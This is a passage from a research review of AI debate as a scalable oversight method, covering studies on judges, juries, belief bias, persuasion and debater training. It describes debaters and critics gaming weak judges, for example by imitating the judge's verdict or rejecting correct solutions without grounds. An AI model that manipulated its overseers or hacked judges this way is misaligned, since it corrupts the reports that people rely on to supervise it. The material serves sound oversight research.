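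The judges may also have done little checking themselves. In the three pairs that gained in May, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's. On the programming problems, the large Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it labeled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics make more mistakes on hard problems, which explains some of the drop. Even so, Elasky and colleagues conclude in the June post that the judges were probably largely rubber-stamping the critic's opinion, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves. The high rates of checking reported in May do not rule this out, because they cover only correct verdicts.

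Copying a more capable critic works as long as the critic is honest. These critics had little reason to lie, because they could agree with the proposer and nobody had trained them to win. Julian, a reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected in a comment on the post that this is not adversarial debate and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a model that marks answers with some help. The original debate proposal is meant to work even when the judge can trust neither side, and a judge that copies the critic would fail as soon as the critic had something to gain by lying. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format is not adversarial and said they plan to train models in both adversarial and non-adversarial games.

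Letting the critic agree may also explain part of the difference from the 2024 results. In open debate, the second debater had to attack right answers as well as wrong ones, and judges accepted fewer of the right ones. But the two studies used different models, tasks and measures, and Elasky and colleagues do not try to fully reconcile the results.

Julian also worried that macro-F1 favours debate. If half of all answers are right, a judge who guesses at random gets a macro-F1 of 0.50 when approving half the answers, but 0.40 when approving 90%. Consultants make judges more inclined to approve, so consultancy could score lower for this reason alone. Elasky and colleagues replied that for the large Qwen pair on programming, two guessing judges with the observed approval rates would differ by only about one point, compared with the 14 they measured. They also recalculated the results with Youden's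 J, the share of right answers a judge approves minus the share of wrong answers it approves, which is zero for any guesser. All five gains over consultancy remained significant.

### Judges and debaters across a wider range

Each of these pairs covers a single gap in ability. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models as both judges and debaters, following the 2024 design with assigned sides and three rounds. They used 20 questions from each of four sets, and in two of the sets they hid an article from the judge. They gave each model one rating for how often it judged correctly and another for how often its debates led a judge to the wrong answer. They then compared both with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

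On three of the four sets, models with higher Arena ratings were better judges. The debaters' ratings in the game stayed flat as their Arena ratings rose, so debates between strong models misled judges about as often as debates between weak ones. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a capable judge could cope with very persuasive debaters. They also note that a flat line is unsurprising because the game is adversarial. The flat result is less encouraging than the rise in accuracy that Khan's team found.

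They then estimated how well a weak model could oversee a much stronger one through a chain in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the next overseer. The chain works only if every step succeeds, so two steps that each succeed 70% of the time both succeed only 49% of the time. For a gap of 400 Arena points, at which people would prefer the weaker model's answer about 9% of the time, the best chain for debate had an estimated success rate of 51.7%.

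A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so debate's estimated success rate is less than two points above chance. Elasky and colleagues cite it as the best of the paper's four oversight games. The other three, such as finding a flaw deliberately hidden in a program, had success rates of 9.4% to 13.5%, but a random player would almost never win them. Debate's estimate is also rough, because it relies on 20 questions per set and on the assumption that ratings keep following a straight line.

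Nearly all the debates in this setting have been free-form: the debaters write ordinary prose and don't have to split their arguments into smaller claims. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this format. A research note from November 2026 found little or no gain from debate in auditing research code, which is closer than puzzles to the work that developers will need to supervise.

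## Human judges who start with mistaken beliefs

People judging a question about medicine or technology often already have an opinion on it, unlike readers of an unfamiliar science fiction story, who have none about its characters. Irving and colleagues discussed this problem in 2018 under the heading "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?" If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other may be unable to change the judge's mind. The second debater's argument may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not, and because neither debater disputes them, the debate may never establish them.

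Belief bias is the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Irving and colleagues expected the best debaters to try to reduce or amplify this bias in judges, which would help the honest side if reducing it is easier and hurt it otherwise. They inferred from the complexity argument that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits debate in practice, but they left open whether people are above that threshold. In case people are not, they suggested using majority votes, giving better judges more weight, teaching people to judge, and identifying the questions that people judge badly.

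### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, selected 68 judges from 650 candidates, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 true-or-false claims about subjects such as how well cloth masks work compared with surgical ones. GPT-4o served as the debaters and consultants. The models had scientific sources to cite, and the judges could ask questions. Debate and consultancy each had 448 sessions of three rounds. The table gives judge accuracy.

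| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Mainstream judges ended up 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The paper's abstract calls this difference an improvement, but about half of it arose because consultancy lowered these judges' accuracy. Among sceptical judges the difference was 4.7 points, which is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.2).

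The sceptics started out almost as accurate as the other judges, so scepticism about the pandemic did little to predict whether a judge would be wrong about a particular claim. The sessions in which a judge's first answer was wrong are a better test of whether debate can correct a mistaken belief. Debate corrected 61.5% of wrong answers given with confidence below 40 out of 100, 50.0% of those between 40 and 70, and 33.3% of those above 70. It also turned 13.1% of the most confident right answers into wrong ones, so confident judges were more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one.

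Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the most confident wrong answers, not significantly different from debate's 33.3%, but it also reversed 26.7% of confident right answers, twice as many as debate did. Overall, judges sided with the consultant in 84% of sessions when it defended the right answer and 63% when it defended the wrong one.

Judges were also better calibrated after debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). Neither score is good, since a judge who reported 50% every time would get 0.25. The sessions came from only 68 people, so they are weaker evidence than if each session had a different judge.

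### Ten unfamiliar technologies

Judges' prior knowledge can also make an oversight method look better than it is. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalysed earlier work on simple oversight protocols and found that the evaluators probably did well partly because they had knowledge the models lacked. Carro and colleagues reduced this problem in their 2026 study by choosing ten subjects few people know much about, including mirror-image molecules and exascale computers, and by recording each judge's answer before the debate.

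Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements, in this example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded research into such flights and concluded they were not viable. The false specific statement always fitted the false general one. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of at most 100 words each, and answered the specific question again. Each person judged only one debate.

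The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs, dropping some at random if necessary. Otherwise, anything that made people doubt their beliefs would raise accuracy if most started out wrong and lower it if most started out right. Including both groups also let the researchers count how many wrong beliefs debate corrected and how many right ones it reversed.

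The table gives the results for people. In the last two rows, each unit is a group of three.

| What happened | Number | Right before | Right after | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | no |
| debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes (*p* = 0.028) |
| debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | no |
| debate, then discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 62.2% | no |
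| debate, then discussion with two models | 105 people | 50.5% | 57.1% | no |
| debate, then majority vote | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | yes (*p* = 0.028) |
| debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | yes (*p* = 0.028) |

In the main result, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) before the debate to 57.6% (53 people) afterwards. Random guessing would give 46 right answers on average, and 53 or more about one time in eleven, so the final accuracy on its own is not clearly better than guessing.

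The changes of mind are more informative. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four the other way. If the debates had only made people switch at random, 13 or 14 of these 23 switches would have been corrections. The debates evidently gave judges some help in telling which side was right.

Participants in the two discussion experiments also read a debate and answered alone before any discussion began. Adding them to the 92 gives 324 people, of whom 157 (48%) were right before the debate and 190 (59%) after it. The final accuracy is clearly better than chance, but the gain is ten points, compared with 16 among the original 92. If a developer used such verdicts as rewards, about two in five rewards would go to the wrong debater.

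The comparison with consultancy is less certain than it may appear from the table. The final accuracies differ by nine points, and with groups of this size, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The consultancy group had also started ten points higher, and 48 of its 80 members held the right general belief. The clearer difference is that consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 while their accuracy fell slightly. In debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68 and accuracy also rose.

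Of the 45 people in the debate experiment who held the wrong general belief, nine gave the right specific answer before the debate and 20 did afterwards. This large improvement was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and more than half were still wrong. Among the 47 with the right general belief, the number giving the right specific answer rose from 29 to 33, which was not significant either. Carro and colleagues chose topics on which people would have weak beliefs, so these judges should have been fairly easy to persuade. Results from the confident judges in the COVID-19 study suggest that stronger beliefs would be harder to correct.

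### A persuader with no opponent

Consultancy shows what happens when nobody contradicts a model, but the consultants in these studies had little room to write and no special preparation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence on unopposed persuasion. In its first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the proposals and researched them in advance.

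The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did on a 100-point scale. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

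The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when they were hearing falsehoods, as the correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and the feeling that the other party had lied was 0.05. The effects on opinion mostly faded, with the AI systems' effect shrinking from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later.

These experiments do not test debate, because nobody answered the persuader. Policy proposals also have no agreed right answer, so the results cannot show whether truth has an advantage. In a debate, both sides are usually copies of the same model with the same word limit, so neither can gain an advantage by writing more. But if readers seldom notice false claims on their own, they need the other debater to point those claims out, and they must be willing to believe that debater.

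### Tricks and blind spots

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues studied whether rhetoric can sway a judge when there is an opponent. Two models accused different suspects in a detective story, and 369 people each read one debate and chose a culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use one of four devices: anchoring the judge on an early claim, logical fallacies, professional jargon, or extra length. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. It gained 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the separate devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own.

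Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction, so the figure describes devices selected for effectiveness. Training would also select for such devices. But the other side's speeches were left unchanged, so the opponent could not expose a fallacy or translate the jargon. The experiment therefore shows that people do not fully discount these devices by themselves. It does not show how much an opponent's responses, the protection debate is supposed to provide, would weaken the devices' effect. In training, both debaters could also learn the same devices, and the effects might partly cancel out.

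A protocol can average out a judge's random errors by sampling enough answers, as *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes, but it cannot average out consistent errors. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argued that debaters can exploit consistent errors by steering the argument towards the judge's blind spots.

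Suppose a liar could support a false answer with any one of 200 false claims, and the judge has an independent 1% chance of believing each one. The judge looks 99% reliable on a random claim. But the chance that the judge believes at least one of the 200 is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, and a liar who can find that claim will steer the debate to it. The judge then fails the condition of being right about the last claim, like the judge who thought 15 was prime.

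Neither belief experiment tested this kind of steering. In the 2026 study, the debaters defended assigned statements and did not know what the judge believed. Debaters who know the judge's beliefs may use that information, as models did in the 2025 experiments on moral dilemmas after reading a description of the judge.

### Juries

As a partial remedy, Voudouris proposed debate-by-jury, in which several people judge each debate. If three jurors each believe a given false claim 1% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will believe it only about 0.03% of the time. The chance that the liar can find a usable claim among the 200 then drops from 87% to about 6%. If all three jurors share the same mistaken beliefs, the chance stays at 87%.

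Shared errors also limit what larger juries can achieve. Suppose each juror is right 58% of the time, independently of the others and equally often on every question. A majority of 101 such jurors would be right about 95% of the time. Suppose instead that 80% of people are right about each of 60 questions out of 100, and only 25% are right about each of the other 40. The average juror is still right 58% of the time, but a large jury gets the first 60 questions right and the other 40 wrong, so its accuracy is 60%. On those 40 questions, the jury does worse than a single juror, who would be right a quarter of the time.

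The human votes that Carro and colleagues report are consistent with this. The voters never met; the researchers later formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate in different experiments. The votes therefore reuse judgments already counted and are not separate evidence that debate works. If three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The 324 individual judges were 59% accurate, which gives a majority accuracy of about 63%, close to the 62.5% that the groups achieved. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in 47 groups instead of 45, too small a difference to show that weighting helps.

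After the debate, the majority vote was correct 83.3% of the time in groups where most members held the right general belief, and 41.7% of the time in groups where most held the wrong one. Debate also helped the second kind of group, whose accuracy was 19.4% beforehand. But if nobody knows the answer to a question, a developer cannot tell which kind of group is judging it.

Discussing the debate did not improve on voting. In the discussion experiment, small groups of people chatted by text for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people instead discussed the debate with two models that argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not significant.

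### Model judges with borrowed beliefs

Both research teams also tried to simulate mistaken judges with language models, with different results. Rahman and colleagues gave model judges personas that combined a demographic profile with beliefs about COVID-19. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for model judges without personas. The team also tested claims about climate change, but only with model judges.

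In Carro and colleagues' experiments, results depended heavily on the model. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that was not quite significant, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models started well above the human judges, probably because they had learned many of the relevant facts in training.

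To get mistaken judges, Carro and colleagues had to tell the models what to believe. After debate, Claude moved further towards the belief it was given, but not significantly. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the right general belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy with the wrong belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions told judges to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen these instructions as conflicting. A model that keeps a false belief may therefore be following instructions, which makes it a doubtful substitute for a person who is actually mistaken.

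The same caution applies to the model juries, but they illustrate the danger of shared errors. Juries made up only of copies of Claude did not benefit significantly from voting, and seven copies did no better than three. Requiring three copies to agree on a verdict lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority tended to give way. In three-judge discussions without forced agreement, minority judges with the right general belief abandoned a right answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong belief abandoned a wrong answer only 17.7% of the time.

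Discussion worked better in juries drawn from five different models. With seven judges, it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while in juries of Claude copies accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed juries also had varied demographic personas, so the benefit may have come from the personas, the different models or both. Carro and colleagues did not test independent voting in mixed juries, where Voudouris's argument gives the most reason to expect an improvement. Their debaters also had no chance to search for claims that a whole jury would get wrong.

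## Training debaters on assigned sides and simulating training by selection

Most debaters tested so far were not trained on whether they won or lost, so these tests can't show whether rewarding wins, as in the 2018 proposal, would make debaters better at exposing lies or better at fooling the judge.

### A first attempt at Anthropic

Ansh Radhakrishnan described the first attempt in a research update from Anthropic (2023). Two copies of Claude 2 each wrote one argument for an assigned answer to a question about a story from the QuALITY dataset. The judge, another version of Claude 2, could not read the story. Neither debater saw the other's argument, because earlier models at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds. Reinforcement learning rewarded each debater according to how strongly the judge preferred its answer. Radhakrishnan trained the judge on the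 correct answers at the same time.

The debaters became more persuasive, and judge accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. But each figure is an average over all the debaters, weak and strong, so the rise reflects the judge's training, not the debaters'. Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. A second judge, which saw the question and the two answers but no arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the wording of the answers was often enough to identify the right one. Seeing the arguments improved accuracy by about 6 points at the start of training and 11 at the end.

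A developer would not have the right answers to the questions that most need debate. Radhakrishnan proposed training a judge on tasks with known answers, freezing it, and then training debaters on a new task to see whether the judge's verdicts became reliable.

### Self-play before a fixed judge

Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters, which were copies of the small model Llama 3 8B, to argue for assigned answers to QuALITY questions before a fixed judge. In each of two rounds, both sides wrote at the same time. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was much more capable than the debaters but could not read the story, which created an information gap.

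The researchers first fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts from the experiments by Michael's and Khan's teams. Before fine-tuning, the judge sided with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. In a preliminary update on the project, NYU's Alignment Research Group also described two cruder weaknesses. The judge's error rate rose by 10 percentage points if the dishonest debater began and ended its speech by restating the question with its own answer. Ending the speech with a line that imitated the judge's verdict had a similar effect. Fine-tuning removed both weaknesses, which the debaters might otherwise have learned to exploit during training.

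The debaters started by imitating transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters, then practised against copies of themselves. Whenever it was one side's turn in a practice debate, that side wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. Two rounds produced four finished debates. A speech's score was the judge's average confidence in the speaker's side across the debates that contained it.

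Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, making the better output more likely relative to the other while keeping the model close to its starting point. In the variant that Arnesen and colleagues used, the strength of the preference depends on how far apart the two scores are. If the two speeches have scores *C*₁ and *C*₂, the model learns to prefer the first with probability

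1 / (1 + e^(−7(*C*₁ − *C*₂))).

Scores of 80% and 70% for two speeches give a target probability of 67% that the first is preferred, while scores of 90% and 30% give 98.5%. The standard method would treat the first speech as certain to be preferred in both cases.

Arnesen and colleagues tested the trained models on 433 new questions. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself from the same training run rose from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (*p* < 10⁻⁶), although nobody had rewarded the debaters for accuracy or trained the judge on their debates. Consultants trained the same way also became more convincing, with their win rate rising from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

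The table gives judge accuracy averaged over the whole training run. The last two columns split the questions by which answer the debater would have chosen for itself before self-play. It chose correctly 66% of the time.

| What the judge read | All questions | Debater would choose correctly | Debater would choose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| one consultant | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| a consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
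| a consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate and a single consultant differ by nine points, and seven of those points remain when neither side can see the other's case. The other two come almost entirely from questions that the debater itself would have answered wrongly. A supervisor is most useful on those questions, but there were only about 150 of them.

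Rebuttals apparently contributed little, since the judge was just as accurate after one-round debates, in which debaters cannot reply to each other. By the end of training, debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as at the start. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, though this drop was barely significant, and almost all the quotations in their second speeches repeated those in their first. The debaters that did best with the trained judge also did best with an untrained GPT-4o judge (a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants), so what they learned was not specific to the judge used to train them.

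### Why the baselines stopped keeping up

The preliminary update had been less favourable to debate. NYU's Alignment Research Group found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more skilled, but the same was true of consultants when the judge read two of them side by side. Overall accuracy was about the same in both formats. The debates had only one round, and the group expected the benefits of opposition to appear in longer debates.

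In the later paper, accuracy rose with skill only in debate, and the extra round does not seem to be the reason. Arnesen and colleagues also trained models for one-round debates, and the judge still became more accurate as the debaters improved. In a single round, a debate and a pair of consultancies look the same to the judge, who reads two independently written speeches. The formats differ only in training, where debaters earn rewards for speeches that beat an opposing speech and consultants for speeches that convince the judge on their own. At first, the judge was equally accurate with both kinds of model. In the second half of training, it was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the differences were significant except in comparisons with the final consultant.

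A more likely reason is that the differences in skill had different sources. The preliminary study compared 16 debaters, made by applying four levels of best-of-N selection to each of four models, only one of which had gone through preference optimisation. A larger model will probably write better arguments whether or not it has an opponent. The later paper compared successive versions of one model, so the differences between them came from what the training rewarded. The group had also switched models and changed the optimisation method, so this explanation is not certain.

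These one-round results are some of the best evidence that having an opponent matters in training, because the opponent changed what the debaters learned without ever replying to them. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks weaker next to a well-supported one, so debaters gain less from tactics like unsupported claims. However, the effect was small, and they observed it in one small model on one kind of question.

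### More accurate judges and more accurate models

A month after the paper came out, Michael (2024) gave a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that listed the remaining gaps. The main one was that debate had made the supervisor more accurate, whereas the goal is to train more accurate models. Training debaters on assigned sides cannot do this. The table suggests that the model could have learned from the judge's verdicts, since the judge was right in 77% of the debates and the model's own choices were right only 66% of the time.

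When models choose their own answers to an open-ended question, both debaters may be wrong, and it is unclear how a judge should choose between two wrong answers so that training moves the model towards the right one. Michael also thought that models were still poor at debating and judging. Making debate competitive would probably take as much human feedback as developers already use to train models from human ratings.

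Michael also rejected the argument that debate would solve alignment by letting people ask a truthful model what it ought to do. People's instructions often fail to express what they want, and what they think they want may not be what they would want after reflection. A judge who sees only the instruction and the model's answer can't correct for either problem.

### Selection on both sides

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment let the proposer choose its own answer and measured whether that answer was right. They simulated training with best-of-N, selecting each solution by how well it held up against actual critiques, and they could select the critiques too. Khan and colleagues had earlier selected each argument against a placeholder reply.

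Suppose a proposer writes three solutions to a programming problem, and a critic writes two critiques of each. The judge gives the probability that each solution is correct, first without a critique and then with each of its two critiques.

| Solution | Correct? | No critique | First critique | Second critique | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
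| B | yes | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| C | no | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Without a critic, the proposer scores highest with A, which is wrong. An ordinary critic is equally likely to use either critique, so each answer gets the average of its two scores, and B scores higher. A fully optimised critic always uses the more damaging critique, so each answer gets the lower of its two scores, and B still scores higher.

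Best-of-N makes it possible to increase this pressure gradually. If the proposer draws *n* times from *N* solutions, with repeats allowed, and keeps the highest-scoring one, it ends up with the solution ranked *r*th from the bottom with probability

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With one draw, the proposer gives the correct solution, B, a third of the time. Without a critic, the judge ranks B second, so ten draws lead to judge hacking, in which the judge's average score rises from 0.77 to 0.90 while accuracy falls to 2%. With either critic, the judge ranks B first, and ten draws raise accuracy to 98%.

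If the proposer can also write rebuttals, each critique has several possible rebuttals, and the choices are calculated backwards from that last step. The proposer picks the best rebuttal to each critique, the critic picks the critique that leaves the solution with the lowest score after that rebuttal, and the proposer picks the solution whose resulting score is highest. Rebuttals can also help a wrong answer. If a misleading rebuttal raises A's lowest score from 0.20 to 0.65 and no other score changes, A beats B.

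Arcadia Alignment generated 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question took more than 52,000 model calls and cost about $500, so the main experiment used only 28. The questions covered programming, visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check each step. The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judge was a smaller Qwen model that answered only "yes" or "no". The team chose questions that Sonnet rarely or only sometimes got right, to leave room for improvement.

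Optimising the proposer against the judge alone lowered answer accuracy on the programming problems but raised it by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming problems and the proofs. Rebuttals further improved results on the programming problems and the puzzles but worsened them on the proofs. Debate helped more on the programming problems and the puzzles than giving the proposer as many extra tokens as the debate used, but the extra tokens worked better on the proofs.

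Optimising the critic as well did not detectably change answer accuracy on any of the three tasks. The pattern was similar with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions chosen more broadly.

### Better critics with little effect

Selecting the more damaging critique matters only if it changes the ranking. In the example with three solutions it does not, because the ordinary critic already puts B first. If the two critiques of A had left its score at 0.90 and 0.50, A's average of 0.70 would beat B's 0.65, and only the optimised critic would put B ahead of A. Such cases may have been too rare to show up in 28 questions. The estimates also became noisier as the critic relied on fewer critiques, so Arcadia Alignment could not rule out a small benefit.

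Optimising the critic helped on five of the ten programming problems because the best critiques gave a concrete input on which the program failed. It made things worse on another problem, where even a strong critique described a plausible flaw in the program's search method but then showed the program handling two examples correctly.

Selection can reward a critique that persuades the judge with a wrong calculation, as one of the successful critiques did. The problem was to find how many random moves, on average, a walker needs to visit every point of a branching network. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. A weak critique tested the formula on three points in a line, with the walker starting in the middle, and wrongly confirmed its answer of six. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A strong critique tested the same case, said the right answer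 was four, and brought the judge's estimate down to zero. The right answer is five, because the walker takes one move to reach an end and an average of four more to reach the other. The strong critique was right that the formula fails, but the judge did not notice the error in its calculation, and a similar error could have led the judge to reject a correct solution.

A follow-up comment on the post separates the benefit of averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques, which makes each solution's score less noisy, from the benefit of selecting the most damaging one. Averaging had a large effect, while selection had very little effect except on the programming problems with rebuttals. Part of the apparent benefit of an opponent may therefore come from asking the judge about the same solution many times.

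### What selection leaves out

Selection can only choose among critiques that the model already writes, so it can't produce a counterexample that the critic fails to work out in 50 attempts. Training might teach the critic how, since reinforcement learning can gradually reach behaviour that the original model would almost never produce, as Wells and colleagues note in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (2026). Arcadia Alignment also turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. Critics therefore often raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, which gave the judge reason to distrust them. Both limitations make the benefit of a better critic less likely to appear in the results.

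In a long training run, the proposer could also learn which mistakes a fixed critic tends to miss and make them everywhere. The team at Arcadia expects its method to show the direction in which training would push a model, and considers success under selection necessary, but not sufficient, for success in training. It doesn't seem necessary, though, if training can teach the critic something that selection can't find. In preliminary runs for their 2026 reinforcement-learning study, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with an untrained critic did no better than training against the judge alone, and concluded that training the critic too was essential.

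The two findings are compatible because a prompted critic may be enough while the proposer is only choosing among its ordinary solutions, but may stop being enough once the proposer has learned to beat it. Some of Arcadia's accuracy curves started to bend downwards even with a critic present, which could be an early sign of this.

The complexity argument depends on a strong opponent because a weak one may miss the lie. If an ordinary critic already catches most of the wrong solutions a better critic would, making the critic stronger can't help much, and the experiment barely tests the theory. The null result would count against the theory if wrong solutions regularly got past the ordinary critic, a much better critic could identify their flaws, and the judge still accepted them. Arcadia plans to look for questions on which optimising the proposer against an ordinary critic stops working,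 since a stronger opponent should start to matter there.

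## Reinforcement learning against a weaker judge

Reinforcement learning can teach debaters things that best-of-N selection cannot find. In 2026, two groups used it to train a proposer and a critic together on mathematics problems. The researchers had an answer key that the judge lacked, so they could check whether rewarding wins had made the answers more accurate, which was not possible in the runs with assigned sides.

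In both studies, debate produced more accurate answers than training the proposer alone with the same weak judge. Wells and colleagues saw the judge's verdicts get much worse during training, but Kenton and colleagues found that debate kept them reliable for much longer.

### Better answers from a worse judge

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a public set of competition problems. The model played both proposer and critic. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, which the team did not train. In the shorter version of the debate, the judge read a solution and one critique. In the longer version, the proposer answered the critique and the critic then replied.

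Debate had worked less well when both debaters proposed an answer, as in the 2018 game. The two copies often wrote essentially the same solution, then either agreed or argued about details that didn't matter.

The team also trained the proposer alone in two ways. One based the reward on the judge's verdict on the solution, which amounts to open consultancy. The other based it on the answer key. Wells and colleagues expected debate to do at least as well as the first method and no better than the second. Answer accuracy on new problems rose in every run, and both versions of debate came out between these two methods. When the team used the Qwen model itself as the judge, all four methods gave similar results. That judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

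The critic also learned to mislead the judge. In the longer debates with the Llama judge, judge accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, for example as incomplete or below the standard of a proof, without finding a mistake. It also learned to agree with the solution at first and then call it wrong in its closing turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge's accuracy also fell, but more slowly.

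Answers probably kept improving, even though the judge rejected so many good ones, because the training compared each solution's reward with the average for all eight solutions the proposer wrote to the same problem. Suppose six of the eight are right, and the judge approves right solutions 90% of the time and wrong ones 60% of the time. The average reward is 0.825, so a right solution gets 0.075 more than average and a wrong one 0.225 less. If the critic then lowers the approval rates to 40% and 10%, the average falls to 0.325, but these differences stay the same. Judge accuracy drops from 77.5% to 52.5% without changing what the proposer learns. The proposer would stop learning only if the critic closed the gap between the two approval rates.

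Wells and colleagues blame the game's rules for the critic's behaviour. The critic was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution, so it had no incentive to admit that a solution was right. It also always spoke last. They suggest penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides write their closing statements simultaneously. They don't know whether these changes would produce a sound protocol or only subtler failures.

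The results come from a single random seed, although the team's other experiments pointed the same way. The researchers hoped for a positive result and worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. The debaters' prompts also encouraged them to seek the truth, and the team did not test how much this mattered. The team also did not run a version with a fixed critic, so it is unclear whether training the critic helped. For these reasons, Wells and colleagues make no claim about which method is better.

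### Google DeepMind's runs

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published a study meant to imitate a developer who uses the previous generation of models to supervise the next. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept frozen. Working alone, the judge solved about 66% of the problems. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

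One model played both proposer and critic, with a different prompt for each. It reasoned privately before every turn and showed only the finished text to its opponent and the judge. The judge then gave eight independent verdicts on whether the proposer's final answer was right. The proposer's reward was the share *r* of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − *r*, so a six-to-two vote for the proposer gave them 0.75 and 0.25 respectively.

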